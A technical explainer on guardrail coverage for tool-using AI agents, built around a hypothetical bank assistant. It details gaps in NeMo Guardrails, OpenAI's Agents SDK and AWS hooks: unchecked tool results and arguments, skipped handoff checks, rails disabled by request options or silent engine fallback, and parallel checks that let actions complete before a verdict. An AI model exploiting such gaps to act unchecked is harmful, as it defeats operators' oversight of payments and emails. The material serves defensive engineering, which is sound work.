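For agents with tools, NVIDIA recommends passthrough mode, in which the toolkit passes the conversation to the main model without wrapping it in its own prompt. The toolkit's internal tasks, such as working out a canonical form, don't need tools and may give wrong results if the model has access to them. Input and output rails still run in this mode.

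NVIDIA demonstrates the gap with two invented tools. One returns a share price of $180. The other returns a client's ID, which the developer has set to "BOMB ME". The system prompt tells the assistant to use the client ID in its replies, and the user asks for NVIDIA's share price for John Smith. NVIDIA runs this with three configurations and gives the typical output of each:

| Configuration | Typical output |
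|---|---|
| No rails | "Client ID BOMB ME — NVIDIA (NVDA) stock price: $180.00." |
| Input rails only | The same |
| Input and output rails | "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." |

In the middle configuration, the input rail worked correctly. It checked and approved a harmless question, and the offensive text arrived afterwards in a message that the rail doesn't check.

The output rail caught the text because the answer repeated it. If the tool had returned a false share price instead, the answer would have been wrong but inoffensive, and a filter for harmful language would probably have let it through. The refusal also withheld the harmless share price from the user. A check on the tool result could have removed the ID and let the model answer with the rest.

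LLMRails has execution rails, which according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* cover a tool call's arguments and results. The Colang runtime applies these rails to the actions it carries out, so they don't run when the application runs the function itself, as in the demonstration. The developer could send each result to the toolkit's `check()` function before adding it to the conversation, but then the application's code has to trigger the check.

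### A check on every loop that covers one field

GuardrailsMiddleware seems to solve the problem by running throughout the agent's loop. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, input rails run before every model call and output rails run after every model response, including responses that only request a tool. In the gym example, the input and output rails each run twice.

But these rails check only a message's `content` field, and a tool call's arguments are in a separate field, `tool_calls`. NVIDIA's example is a call to `send_email` with a social security number in the body. The output rails run on this response, but the social security number goes to the email tool unchecked. The `content` field is also often empty, which causes some rails to raise a false alarm.

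The input rails run again before the next model call, but they don't check the tool's result either. A log of the gym run could therefore show four successful rounds of checks, none of which covered the argument or the payment references. Coverage would be 1 if measured by model calls, but much lower if measured by text.

The middleware can still stop a tool call when the model writes an explanation alongside it. If an output rail blocks the explanation, the middleware replaces the whole response with a refusal that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

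NVIDIA recommends keeping the output rails on to check the final answer. This protects the customer from a bad answer, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

### Tool names, argument schemas and call identifiers

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two IORails rails made for tool traffic. One checks the model's tool calls before the application receives them. The other checks the tool results that the application sends back, before the model processes them. Both are ordinary code and make no model calls.

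The rail for tool calls blocks any call to a tool that the developer hasn't declared. It also checks the arguments against the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. If the bank declares only `find_payments`, with a required text argument named `merchant`, the rail blocks any call to `close_account` and any call to `find_payments` that omits `merchant`.

The rail for results checks that each result has the identifier of an earlier tool call, names the same tool and contains text or a list of content blocks. Each call can have only one result. If the application attaches a customer's payments to an identifier that doesn't exist in the conversation, the rail blocks the request.

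Neither rail checks whether a result is safe. The client ID from NVIDIA's demonstration would pass both, because the tool is on the list, the arguments are valid, the identifiers match and "BOMB ME" is text. The application also resends the conversation each time, so the rail can confirm that a call and a result in it match, but not that the function produced the result.

Schemas can enforce more policy than these examples suggest. JSON Schema, the format that IORails uses, can restrict an argument to a list of values or set a maximum for a number. The bank declares its tools with each request, so it could restrict `send_email` to the current customer's registered address. A call with any other address would then fail without a model having to judge it. Such a schema lists what is permitted, which is the approach Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. This approach can't help with the body of the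 email, which has to be free text.

These two rails support only one of OpenAI's request formats, and they don't check the arguments of tools that the model's provider runs, such as a built-in web search. They run only on the IORails engine, which NVIDIA still calls experimental. NVIDIA lists on-off switches for tool rails on both IORails and LLMRails, but these two don't run on LLMRails. A misspelt rail name can send an IORails configuration back to LLMRails, and the two rails then don't run.

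### Reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers return this text to the application. According to NVIDIA, the output rails on both NeMo engines check only the final answer, not the reasoning.

This matters most when somebody can see the reasoning. If a request to IORails includes generation options, such as a request for a log, IORails returns the reasoning in a separate field. Otherwise, it puts the reasoning at the front of the answer. A chat window that displayed this text unedited would show customers reasoning that no rail had checked. That reasoning might include another customer's details from a tool result, which the model had correctly left out of its answer.

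On LLMRails, developers can write their own check of the model's reasoning. NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* explains that output rails can read the reasoning from the variable `$bot_thinking`. A developer can search it for forbidden phrases or add it to the prompt of a self-check, so that the checking model considers both the reasoning and the answer.

NVIDIA's simplest example blocks the answer if the model's reasoning contains "confidential" or "internal only". NVIDIA presents it as a teaching aid rather than finished code, and in practice it would block some harmless answers. For example, if a model reasoned that a leaflet wasn't confidential and then quoted it, the rail would block the answer.

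There is less reason to check hidden reasoning than tool calls, because reasoning has no outside effect until it leads to a call or an answer. But it may help a checker interpret an ambiguous call. For example, a £150 transfer looks the same whether the model is paying the customer's gym or following an instruction in a payment reference, and the reasoning may show which.

### A handoff between three agents

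Handoffs create a different gap, because an agent's checks may not run when that agent works. OpenAI says that in its Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails run on the function tools to which the developer attaches them.

Suppose the bank splits its assistant into three agents. The reception agent works out what the customer needs, the disputes agent looks up payments and issues refunds, and the letters agent writes the reply. Their developers give each one an input guardrail and an output guardrail. A customer asks for a refund from the gym, and the task passes through all three:

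| Agent | Its input guardrail | Its output guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Disputes | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Letters | Doesn't run | Runs |

Only two of the six guardrails run, and neither belongs to the disputes agent, the only agent that moves money. That agent's input guardrail would reject a request to send a refund to somebody else's account, and its output guardrail would remove account numbers. The letters agent's output guardrail might catch an account number in the reply, but by then the refund has already gone out.

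Ordinary testing can hide this. If the disputes team tests its agent alone, that agent is both first and last in the chain, so both guardrails run. They stop running when another team puts an agent on either side, even though nobody has changed the disputes agent's code.

OpenAI explains the rule by saying that input guardrails are for user input, and running every agent's input guardrail on the same customer message would waste time. But the disputes agent also acts on text from the reception agent and from tools, and the rule leaves that text to other checks.

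OpenAI's recommended solution is to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The bank could attach a tool guardrail to `issue_refund` that compares the destination account with the customer's own. It would run whenever any agent in the chain called that function. It can reject the call with a message to the agent or stop the run, and a similar guardrail can replace the function's result. The developer can also require human approval, which pauses the run even if the call comes after a handoff.

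Tool guardrails apply only to functions the developer has defined as tools. According to OpenAI, hosted tools don't go through them, and neither do the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A mistake with one of these could do more damage than a mistake with most functions a developer would write. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands and file edits.

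### The case for checking only the ends

Checking each step takes time. If an agent makes 30 tool calls, and a model takes half a second to check each call and another half-second to check each result, the checks add 30 seconds to the run. More checks also produce more false alarms. With 60 independent checks and a 2% false-alarm rate for each, about 70% of harmless runs will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁶⁰).

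*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues for a single check just before the agent delivers its reply. Long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, so checking each one would make the agent noticeably slower. Agent toolkits also differ in where developers can insert code, but the popular ones all allow it just before the reply, so one design works with many toolkits.

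The same work also argues that checking each step separately can miss a pattern that develops over several steps. An agent might read a customer's file and then email a supplier. Each step is normal on its own, and only someone who considers both would ask whether the email contains the file. AgentDoG therefore checks the draft reply together with the full record of tool calls and results, which gives it much more information than an output rail that checks only the answer.

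The check runs too late to prevent any harm except harm that the reply itself would cause. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this and restricts its main evaluation to that kind of harm. For the bank, the check could hold back a letter containing a stranger's account number, but not a refund already sent to the wrong account.

### AWS's reply: choose the check for each tool

A bank can check an agent's steps without running a slow model on every one. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* uses hooks, which are functions the SDK calls at fixed points in an agent's run. One hook checks the user's message before the run starts. Another checks a tool's arguments before the tool runs and can cancel the call. A third checks the tool's result before the agent receives it and can replace it with an error message.

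Each hook sends text to a Bedrock guardrail through the `ApplyGuardrail` call. AWS suggests a full guardrail for incoming messages, lighter checks on tool-call arguments, and checks for unwanted content on results from external sources such as web searches. Fast local code, such as a schema check or a list of allowed values, can handle the simple cases.

The bank could use local code to check the merchant name in `find_payments` and run the slower content check only on the payment references. An email tool would need a check on its arguments, but its result, a delivery confirmation, hardly needs one. Choosing checks this way removes much of the delay in the 60-check example. When a hook cancels a call, the agent can try something else, so a false alarm may waste one step instead of ending the whole task.

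AWS's sample code checks an argument only if it is a string, so a numerical amount or a list of email recipients goes through unchecked. The example with different guardrails for different tools gives each hook the name of the tool it covers. If a developer adds a third tool and forgets to give it a hook, the tool runs with no check on its arguments or results.

### What step-level checks have added in tests

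Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that step-level checks can prevent many harmful actions, but the results depend heavily on the type of checker and how it responds to a problem. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models by giving them the record of an agent's run up to a proposed tool call and asking whether the call was safe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which was built to classify chat messages, caught 81% of the unsafe calls in a set where the user's own request was harmful, but only 15% and 22% in two sets that included harmful instructions from elsewhere. A bank that put this model behind a hook would check most tool calls but miss many of the unsafe ones.

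Mou and colleagues trained a guard for tool calls that caught 94% and 89% of the unsafe calls in those two sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model, caught every unsafe call in one of the sets but also flagged many safe ones, so it classified only 56% of all calls in that set correctly.

They then attached guards to working agents. The table shows results for an agent built on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks with attacks. Both guarded versions used the new guard model. One, built on Meta's LlamaFirewall, ended the run when it detected an attack. The other gave the agent the guard's explanation and let it continue.

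| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Guard ends the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Guard gives the agent feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both responses stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent with feedback completed about twice as many tasks. Stopping the run may therefore cause much of the loss in usefulness that people expect from step-level checks, and a developer can avoid this by giving the agent feedback instead. However, Mou and colleagues note that agents sometimes fail to act on the feedback.

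*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard model on pairs of runs that were identical up to one risky action. Across two tests, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn, the guard cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, it reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

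The same study shows the danger of using a guard in a place it wasn't trained for. An earlier version of AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. If it checked every step of a long task, it would wrongly flag so many safe actions that the agent would be nearly useless.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) measures the separate effects of different checks in systems where agents send each other messages. Without guardrails, 27.1% of attacks succeeded overall. Guarding each agent reduced this to 7.8%, and also checking whether messages between agents stayed within permitted topics reduced it to 5.1%. By themselves, fixed checks on routing, format and capabilities lowered the rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. In one run, an individual agent's guard allowed a request that expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records.

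In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested guards on agents that search the web and write reports. Their system checks the request, the research plan, each source and the finished report. They argue that a harmful source can affect every later stage if nothing stops it early. Across five models, the system improved the rate of successful defence by 16.53% and refused 6% of harmless requests. The 16.53% figure compares guards at all four stages with none, so on its own it doesn't show how much the checks on the plan and sources contributed.

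The headline results of Zheng and colleagues also show only that a guard at each step is much better than no guard. They don't show how much the extra checks would add for a bank that already checks messages and answers.

### A test that would settle the question

Any fair comparison needs an independent record of what the agent did. Toyoda, Leung and U's *guardscope* (2026) gets one from the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls files, processes and network connections. It replays fixed actions through a real agent program, without a language model, and compares the kernel's record with the guardrail's own log. The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent can act, including tool calls, direct network connections and background processes that keep running after a tool call has returned.

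A system can check every tool call and still miss other actions. In one arrangement, the agent's own software and a gateway both checked tool calls. They covered all seven tool calls in the test, but eight other actions, including file writes and network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Going by these separate runs, combining ActPlane with the first arrangement would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

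The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, and Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage, not detection. To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to combine their independent record with tasks like those in *ToolSafe* and *StepGuard*. The same agent would attempt the same tasks with the same guard model, and only the placement of the checks would change:

- the user's message and the final answer
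- the user's message, and the final answer together with the full record of the run
- both ends and every tool call's arguments
- both ends, the arguments and every tool result
- all of these and every message between agents

The tasks should include some that could cause harm through the answer, some through a tool and some through a handoff, along with many harmless tasks of different lengths. The testers should adjust the arrangements until they all interrupt the same share of harmless tasks. Otherwise, an arrangement with more checks could appear safer only because it blocks more. The testers could then compare how many harmful effects occurred under each arrangement and how long the tasks took.

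For agents that can send money or email, checking only the initial input and final output seems unlikely to prevent as much harm as checking every step. Even if the final check sees the full record, it runs after the money or email has been sent. The extra benefit of checking every step may come mostly from a few tools whose effects can't be reversed. If so, the bank should put its strictest checks on `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and could use only a simple check on the results of `find_payments`.

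## Checks that are configured but do not run

A bank can configure a check on every call to `issue_refund` and still send unchecked refunds. A request may switch the check off, or NeMo Guardrails may load the configuration on an engine that doesn't run the check. Missing Colang imports have a similar effect, but a developer can find those by reading the configuration. The other two causes are often outside the configuration, in the code that sends a request or in the packages on a particular server.

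### The case for choosing and the case for a binding check

Developers want to choose checks for each request mainly because checks take time. In NVIDIA's tests, the first layer of guardrails added about half a second to the average response and raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 83%. Further layers brought detection close to 99%. Throughput fell from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second as NVIDIA added them.

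A developer might also turn off the other rails during testing to find out why one misfires. A check might also be turned off because it would block a legitimate request, as a filter for abusive language would if a fraud investigator asked an internal assistant to summarize a threatening email.

A bank's security team wants a configured check to run on every request, because developers who can turn it off for a good reason can also turn it off by mistake. An auditor who reads the configuration also can't tell which requests skipped the check. With Amazon's organisation policies for Bedrock, the security team can require the check on every request, and developers can't turn it off.

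NVIDIA's figures support the developers' case less than they seem to, because most of the delay came from adding a first layer. Skipping one of several layers therefore saves little time. Developers would have to skip all of them to save much, which the security team most wants to prevent.

### Lists and dictionaries

The program that makes a request to NeMo Guardrails can choose which categories of checks run. It does this with `rails`, one of the generation options passed along with the messages. The six categories are `input`, `output`, `dialog`, `retrieval`, `tool_input` and `tool_output`, and all are on by default.

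Suppose the bank's assistant runs on IORails with an input rail, an output rail and the two tool rails. Some of its letters go to an employee for approval, and a developer decides that those don't need the output rail. Either of these requests turns it off:

```
rails.generate(messages=messages, options={"rails": ["input"]})

rails.generate(messages=messages, options={"rails": {"output": False}})
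```

The first request uses a list, which disables every category it omits, including both tool rails. A call to a tool the bank never declared would therefore reach the application. The second request uses a dictionary, which changes only the categories it names, so the tool rails keep running. The letters look the same in both cases, and the employee who approves them doesn't see the tool calls.

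A correct list can also become outdated. Before the bank's assistant had tools, `["input", "output"]` included every check in its configuration. If the security team later adds tool rails, any request that still contains this list will skip them.

The category names are also easy to confuse. `tool_output` controls the rail on tool calls, which are part of the model's output, and `tool_input` controls the rail on the results that tools return. A developer who wants to stop checking a tool's output could easily switch off `tool_output` and disable the check on tool calls instead. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* uses the clearer names `tool_call` and `tool_result` for the corresponding sections of the configuration file.

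### Naming individual rails

A developer can also give a category a list of individual rails. If the bank has a masking rail and a self-check on its answers, this option appears to select only the first:

```
options={"rails": {"output": ["mask sensitive data on output"]}}
```

Suppose a bank configures two rails, one of them a self-check, and sends a request that names only the other. IORails runs only the named rail. LLMRails checks only whether the request's list of rails is empty, so it runs both. A developer on LLMRails may never notice that the name had no effect. If the bank moves to IORails for speed, the same request starts skipping the self-check, although nobody has edited the request or the configured rails.

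NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.options*, a reference page for the code, shows this form but omits the difference between engines. It also shows an option, `"enforce": False`, for running the rails and reporting what they found without blocking anything. According to NVIDIA's guide to generation options, however, the field is commented out of the source code and works on neither engine. If it worked, a security team could try a new rail on live traffic and count its false alarms before refusing any customers.

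### What a client can choose over HTTP

Programs that contact a NeMo Guardrails server over HTTP can also switch rails on or off. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library API Server Endpoints Reference* shows that each request can include a `guardrails` object with the same switches, and one of its examples turns off the output rails. The client can also select a configuration by name in `config_id`, or combine several in `config_ids`.

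NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model* shows how the client's choice of configurations determines which checks run. It uses three configurations, of which one checks input, one checks output, and one, named `main`, has no guardrails. When the client sends "You are stupid." with `main` alone, the model replies. When the client adds the input-checking configuration, the server refuses the message.

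An operator can prevent clients from choosing a configuration. NVIDIA's *Run the Guardrails Server* describes a single-config mode, in which the operator starts the server with the path to one configuration's folder and clients can use only that configuration. Setting a default gives less protection, because the server uses it only if the request names no configuration. In Red Hat's example, the default configuration is strict, but any request can select a lenient one by name.

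If the operator doesn't supply a configuration path and the server finds no `config` folder, the server loads NVIDIA's example configurations. A request for `content_safety` would then run NVIDIA's example, even if the bank has its own configuration with that name in another folder.

Operators have no documented way to stop callers from turning off rails through `options.rails`. Neither the endpoint reference nor NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.server.api*, which lists the server's settings, includes a setting that makes the server reject or ignore that field. Operators should therefore assume, even in single-config mode, that any program able to reach the server can turn off its rails. Red Hat's deployment can require callers to authenticate, but authentication does not restrict the options they send.

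How much this matters depends on what contacts the server. If only the bank's own backend can, customers cannot change the options, and the risk is a developer's mistake. If a web page contacts the server directly, the request comes from the customer's computer, and the bank does not control its contents.

The bank can add the missing restriction by putting a small program in front of the server and blocking every other route to it. The program would discard the client's `guardrails` object and write its own. It could also let a team add checks by accepting the team's configuration and always placing the bank's baseline after it, because when a request combines configurations, the last one overrides the earlier ones where they conflict.

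NVIDIA's *Running Inference with Guardrails* describes a service that let callers include a whole configuration in a request. The *Release Notes* report that since version 0.24.0 of the library, the server's `/v1/checks` endpoint, which checks text without generating an answer, no longer accepts configurations in requests and uses only those the server has loaded. *Running Checks with Guardrails* explains that the NeMo Platform, a separate NVIDIA product, still accepts them on its own checks endpoint so that developers can try a configuration before saving it.

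### A misspelt tool rail

A check can also disappear without anyone switching it off. Suppose a developer at the bank writes this in the configuration file:

```
rails:
  tool_output:
    flows:
      - tool call validaton
  tool_input:
    flows:
      - tool result validation
```

The first rail's name lacks an "i". IORails accepts only the exact name `tool call validation` in that section, so it can't run the configuration. NVIDIA's `Guardrails` class, which picks an engine for the developer, then loads the file on LLMRails and logs a warning. LLMRails runs neither tool rail, so the bank also loses the correctly named one. Putting a correct name in the wrong section or listing the same name twice has the same effect.

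The assistant starts normally and answers customers. The only sign of the fallback, which NVIDIA describes as silent, is one line in a log. A developer who looks for an explanation may also find conflicting information, because NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* marks both kinds of tool validation as available on both engines, while its list of individual rails shows them running only on IORails.

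The fallback that a typing error causes also happens if the developer adds a dialog or retrieval rail, uses Colang 2.0 or passes in a custom model. A missing package can cause it too. The rail that masks personal data needs a library called Presidio, and if the bank's production server lacks it, IORails rejects the configuration. The developer's laptop has the library, so it runs IORails and passes every test. In production, the same file goes to LLMRails and the tool rails don't run, even though Presidio is unrelated to tools.

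Falling back to LLMRails by default can be reasonable because LLMRails can run all the built-in input, output and retrieval rails. A bank that uses no tool rails would mostly lose speed. If the library refused to start instead, the bank's assistant would be offline for little benefit. The default is harmful when the configuration depends on a feature that only IORails supports.

Newer checks that a developer attaches to a particular tool, such as a pattern search on one argument, also run only on IORails. If a configuration includes one of these and IORails can't run it, NVIDIA's library raises an error instead of falling back. The two general tool rails don't have this protection by default.

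The developer can add it with one argument:

```
rails = Guardrails(config, require_iorails=True)
```

If IORails can't run the configuration, this line raises an error that gives the reason, and the application doesn't start. The bank has to fix the spelling or install the package before any customer can use the assistant. For an assistant that issues refunds, a failed start is much better than a missing check. However, `require_iorails` only guarantees that the application uses the IORails engine, and a request can still switch the tool rails off.

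The HTTP server needs a separate precaution because it uses LLMRails by default. Setting the environment variable `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_IORAILS_ENGINE` to 1 makes it use IORails for the configurations that qualify, but it still falls back to LLMRails for the others. Before deployment, the operator can call `IORails.unsupported_reason(config)` for each configuration. The function returns `None` if IORails can run the configuration and the reason if it can't. Calling it on the production server would also reveal any package missing there.

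### When false alarms lead to removal

Developers sometimes remove a check because it interferes with normal use. Red Hat's introductory configuration blocks any message that contains a person's name, including "My name is John Smith". A bank that copied it would refuse customers who introduced themselves, and a developer would soon turn the check off.

GuardrailsMiddleware has a more awkward version of this problem. A response that only requests a tool has no text, and some output rails, including NVIDIA's self-check on answers, may wrongly flag the empty text. The middleware then replaces the tool request with a refusal. In the gym example, the assistant would never look up the payments, and the customer would be told that the answer broke a content policy.

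NVIDIA documents a workaround:

```
guardrails = GuardrailsMiddleware(
    config_path="./config",
    enable_output_rails=False,
)
```

This stops the false alarms, but it turns off the output rails for every response, including the final answer. In the gym run, the rails misfire on the first response, but the workaround also removes the working check on the second, which the customer reads. NVIDIA warns that the setting also removes the safety net for tool results. In its demonstration, only the output rail kept the offensive client ID from the user.

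IORails handles the same situation more narrowly. If a response contains tool calls and no text, it skips the text output rails for that response and runs them on later ones. A developer who needs the middleware can get a similar result by using its input-only version inside the loop and passing the final answer to `check_async()` before the customer sees it, but the application's code has to make that call every time. Adding a sentence to the self-check's prompt saying that an empty message is acceptable may be enough, although this depends on the checking model following it.

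### Finding out which checks ran

A developer can ask for a record of the rails that ran by adding a log option to the request:

```
options={"log": {"activated_rails": True}}
```

For a harmless message, the log should list every input and output rail in the configuration. A rail that didn't run leaves no entry, so the developer needs a list of the expected rails to compare with the log. On IORails, the main model's call appears as `generation`. LLMRails may instead list dialog steps such as `generate user intent`, which would mean the configuration had fallen back to LLMRails.

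When a rail stops a request, the log ends with that rail, and the rail's `stop` field is true. IORails stops a request both when a check finds a violation and when a check breaks without reaching a verdict, and the `failed` field in the rail's result distinguishes the two cases.

Requesting the log raises an error on LLMRails with Colang 2.0, and neither engine returns it for streamed answers. Traces, which are timed records of the steps in a request, can fill some of these gaps. Both engines support tracing. On IORails, a trace includes one entry, named `guardrails.rail`, for each rail that ran. Red Hat's version records each input and output rail separately.

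Several results are easy to misread:

| Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| `check()` returns `PASSED` | There was no text to check, or the request specified an empty list of rail types |
| `check()` returns `PASSED` for a conversation with tools | The function never runs tool rails |
| Red Hat's checks endpoint returns an empty `activated_rails` list | The rails ran and blocked nothing; `rails_status` lists those that ran |
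| A request has no trace | The bank records only a sample of requests, or the code used IORails' synchronous `check()`, which produces no trace |
| The assistant refuses | The main model may have refused without any rail |

NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* advises developers who need to know that a rail ran to make sure the message isn't empty before they check it. Since version 0.24.0, NVIDIA's `/v1/checks` endpoint has returned an error instead of a pass when the requested kind of rail can't run on the messages supplied. The same release stopped treating an unreadable reply from a content-safety model as a successful check.

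The most direct test is to send a message that a particular rail must block. Red Hat's quickstart does this with an email address, a person's name, the word "password" and a made-up social security number. In each case, the response should include the name of the rail that blocked the message. The quickstart also sends a harmless question about the capital of France to show that the rails don't block everything.

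The bank would need a separate rule-breaking message for each rail. Rails that run one after another stop at the first violation, so a message that breaks every rule tests only the first rail. Each message should also be one the main model would answer if no rail blocked it, such as a question that contains a phone number. Otherwise the model might refuse on its own, and a missing rail would appear to be working.

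Tool rails need a different test because `check()` does not run them. The bank can test the rail on tool results by calling `generate_async()` with a tool result whose identifier matches no earlier call. It can test the rail on tool calls by replacing the model with a stand-in that always returns a call to `close_account`, a tool the bank hasn't declared. If the configuration has fallen back to LLMRails, neither test will produce a block.

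The bank should send these tests through every route real traffic takes, including streamed chat and the nightly job, using each program's normal options. Testing the configuration directly would miss a list in the nightly job's code that turns the rails off. The bank should also repeat the tests after every deployment, because a changed request or a missing package can disable a check without changing the configuration file.

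## Timing and failure: what happens before a verdict arrives, or when none does

A check can run on the right text and still prevent nothing if its verdict comes too late or not at all. Some systems let the model start work while the check is running, and others make it wait. If a check breaks, some systems let the request through (failing open) and others stop it (failing closed).

### A refund that goes out before the verdict

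Suppose a customer writes, "Refund my gym payment, but send it to my brother's account." The bank has an input guardrail that uses a language model to flag requests to pay refunds to somebody else. In this example, with invented times, the guardrail takes 1.5 seconds, the assistant's model takes 0.9 seconds to request `issue_refund`, and the refund takes 0.2 seconds.

| Time | Blocking check | Parallel check |
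|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The check starts | The check and the model both start |
| 0.9 s | The check is still running | The model requests `issue_refund` |
| 1.1 s | The check is still running | The refund has gone to the brother |
| 1.5 s | The check flags the message, and the model never starts | The check flags the message, and the run ends with an error |

The check gives the correct verdict in both columns. But with the parallel check, the customer gets a refusal after the money has been sent, and an employee who finds a blocked request in the log may assume that nothing happened.

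On a harmless request, the parallel check saves time. If the model takes another 1.2 seconds to write its reply after the refund, the customer waits 3.8 seconds with the blocking check and 2.3 with the parallel one.

When a check runs in parallel with the model, a tool can act before the verdict if the check takes longer than the model's first response. Slower checks save more time when run this way, but they also leave more time for something to go wrong. Red Hat's DeBERTa classifier, which takes a median of 45 milliseconds, would nearly always finish before the model requested a tool. Running it in parallel would save so little time that a developer may as well make the model wait for it.

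### Parallel guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

Users objected to this early on. In March 2025, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) proposed a code change to make the agent wait. In its example, an agent with access to a file system might delete files before the guardrail against deletion could stop it. An OpenAI maintainer replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run their check in ordinary Python code before starting the agent.

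The problem came up again in issue 889 on the project's GitHub page. In issue 991, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc reported a worse failure in version 0.1.0. The guardrail correctly raised its error, but OpenAI's traces showed tools running afterwards. A late verdict can't undo completed actions, and here it apparently didn't stop the remaining ones either.

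Two pull requests, 1914 and 1986, proposed fixes. OpenAI merged 1986, which adds a `run_in_parallel` setting to input guardrails, and released it in version 0.6.0 in November 2025. (The release notes for that version don't list 1914.) When `run_in_parallel` is false, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished. The default is still true.

In version 0.8.0, released in 2026, OpenAI made the SDK cancel the model's task when a parallel guardrail triggers. This should prevent some of what adeelmc described. Cancelling the task can't reverse a refund that has already gone out, and it may not stop one in progress, because the same release moved ordinary synchronous tool functions to separate threads, and Python has no safe way to stop a thread partway through a function.

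OpenAI recommends blocking guardrails when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel ones when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Guardrails run in parallel by default, but the examples in OpenAI's guides turn this off, so developers who copy them get blocking checks.

The bank can keep some of the speed without the risk by leaving the message check in parallel and attaching a tool guardrail to `issue_refund`. The tool guardrail has to finish before the function runs, however long the message check takes.

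In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, a developer can make a check block by moving it from the input stage to the preflight stage.

### Starting early but holding the answer

NeMo Guardrails has a safer way to overlap input checks with generation. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an IORails option that starts the input rails and the main model together but returns nothing until the rails have finished. If the rails reject the message while the model is still running, IORails cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, IORails holds the response and discards it if the rails reject the message. If they approve the message, the response still goes through the output rails.

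In the refund example, the model's tool call would be ready at 0.9 seconds, but IORails would hold it until 1.5 seconds and then discard it, so the brother would get nothing. This works because the application can't run `issue_refund` until IORails releases the tool call, whereas the Agents SDK both calls the model and runs the function.

The bank uses more tokens when the model runs during the check. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so out of 1,000 requests the model does some work on 20 that IORails then refuses. If the check takes half a second and the model takes longer, the other 980 customers each get their answer half a second sooner. That seems worthwhile for a chat assistant, but less so for a service where most requests fail the check.

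LiteLLM's `during_call` mode works in much the same way. LiteLLM runs the check alongside the model and withholds the response until the check finishes.

Holding back the answer doesn't help if the harm comes from the model receiving the message. If the bank wants to keep card numbers from an outside model company, a rail that masks them has to finish before the model receives the message. NVIDIA therefore turns speculation off, with a warning, when any input rail rewrites the message. But speculation stays on for a rail that only detects personal data and blocks the message, so the card number has already reached the model company by the time the rail blocks it. A built-in tool that the model's provider runs during the call, such as a web search, could cause a similar problem by sending out a query before the verdict.

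A late verdict therefore does no harm beyond wasting the bank's tokens if the model was allowed to read the message and nobody has seen or acted on its output.

### Checking an answer while the customer reads it

Chat products usually stream answers, showing the text as the model generates it. An output rail needs some text before it can check anything, but the customer wants to start reading right away.

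NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails collects the answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default and runs the output rails on each. The rails also receive the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so they can check a sentence that crosses the boundary. The second check, for example, covers tokens 151 to 400, but only tokens 201 to 400 are new to the customer.

The `stream_first` setting is true by default, so the customer gets each chunk before the rails check it. If the bank's assistant recommends a share at token 150, the customer can read the recommendation before the rail blocks it. The stream then ends with an error message. If `stream_first` is false, the customer never receives the blocked chunk.

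The default saves less time than its name suggests. According to NVIDIA's description, the software fills the whole chunk before releasing any of it, whichever order the developer chooses. The table assumes a model that generates 50 tokens a second and a check that takes half a second. The second and fourth rows change only NVIDIA's order setting.

| Settings | First text appears | Unchecked text the customer may see | Most text in one check |
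|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 200-token chunks, sent first | 4.0 s | 200 tokens | 250 tokens |
| The same chunks, checked first | 4.5 s | None | 250 tokens |
| NVIDIA's low-latency example: 50-token chunks, sent first | 1.0 s | 50 tokens | 70 tokens |
| The same chunks, checked first | 1.5 s | None | 70 tokens |
| NVIDIA's safety-first example: 300-token chunks, checked first | 6.5 s | None | 375 tokens |

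On these figures, sending text before checking it saves half a second, while shrinking the chunk from 200 tokens to 50 saves three seconds. A bank with a slow chat window should probably try smaller chunks before it resorts to sending unchecked text.

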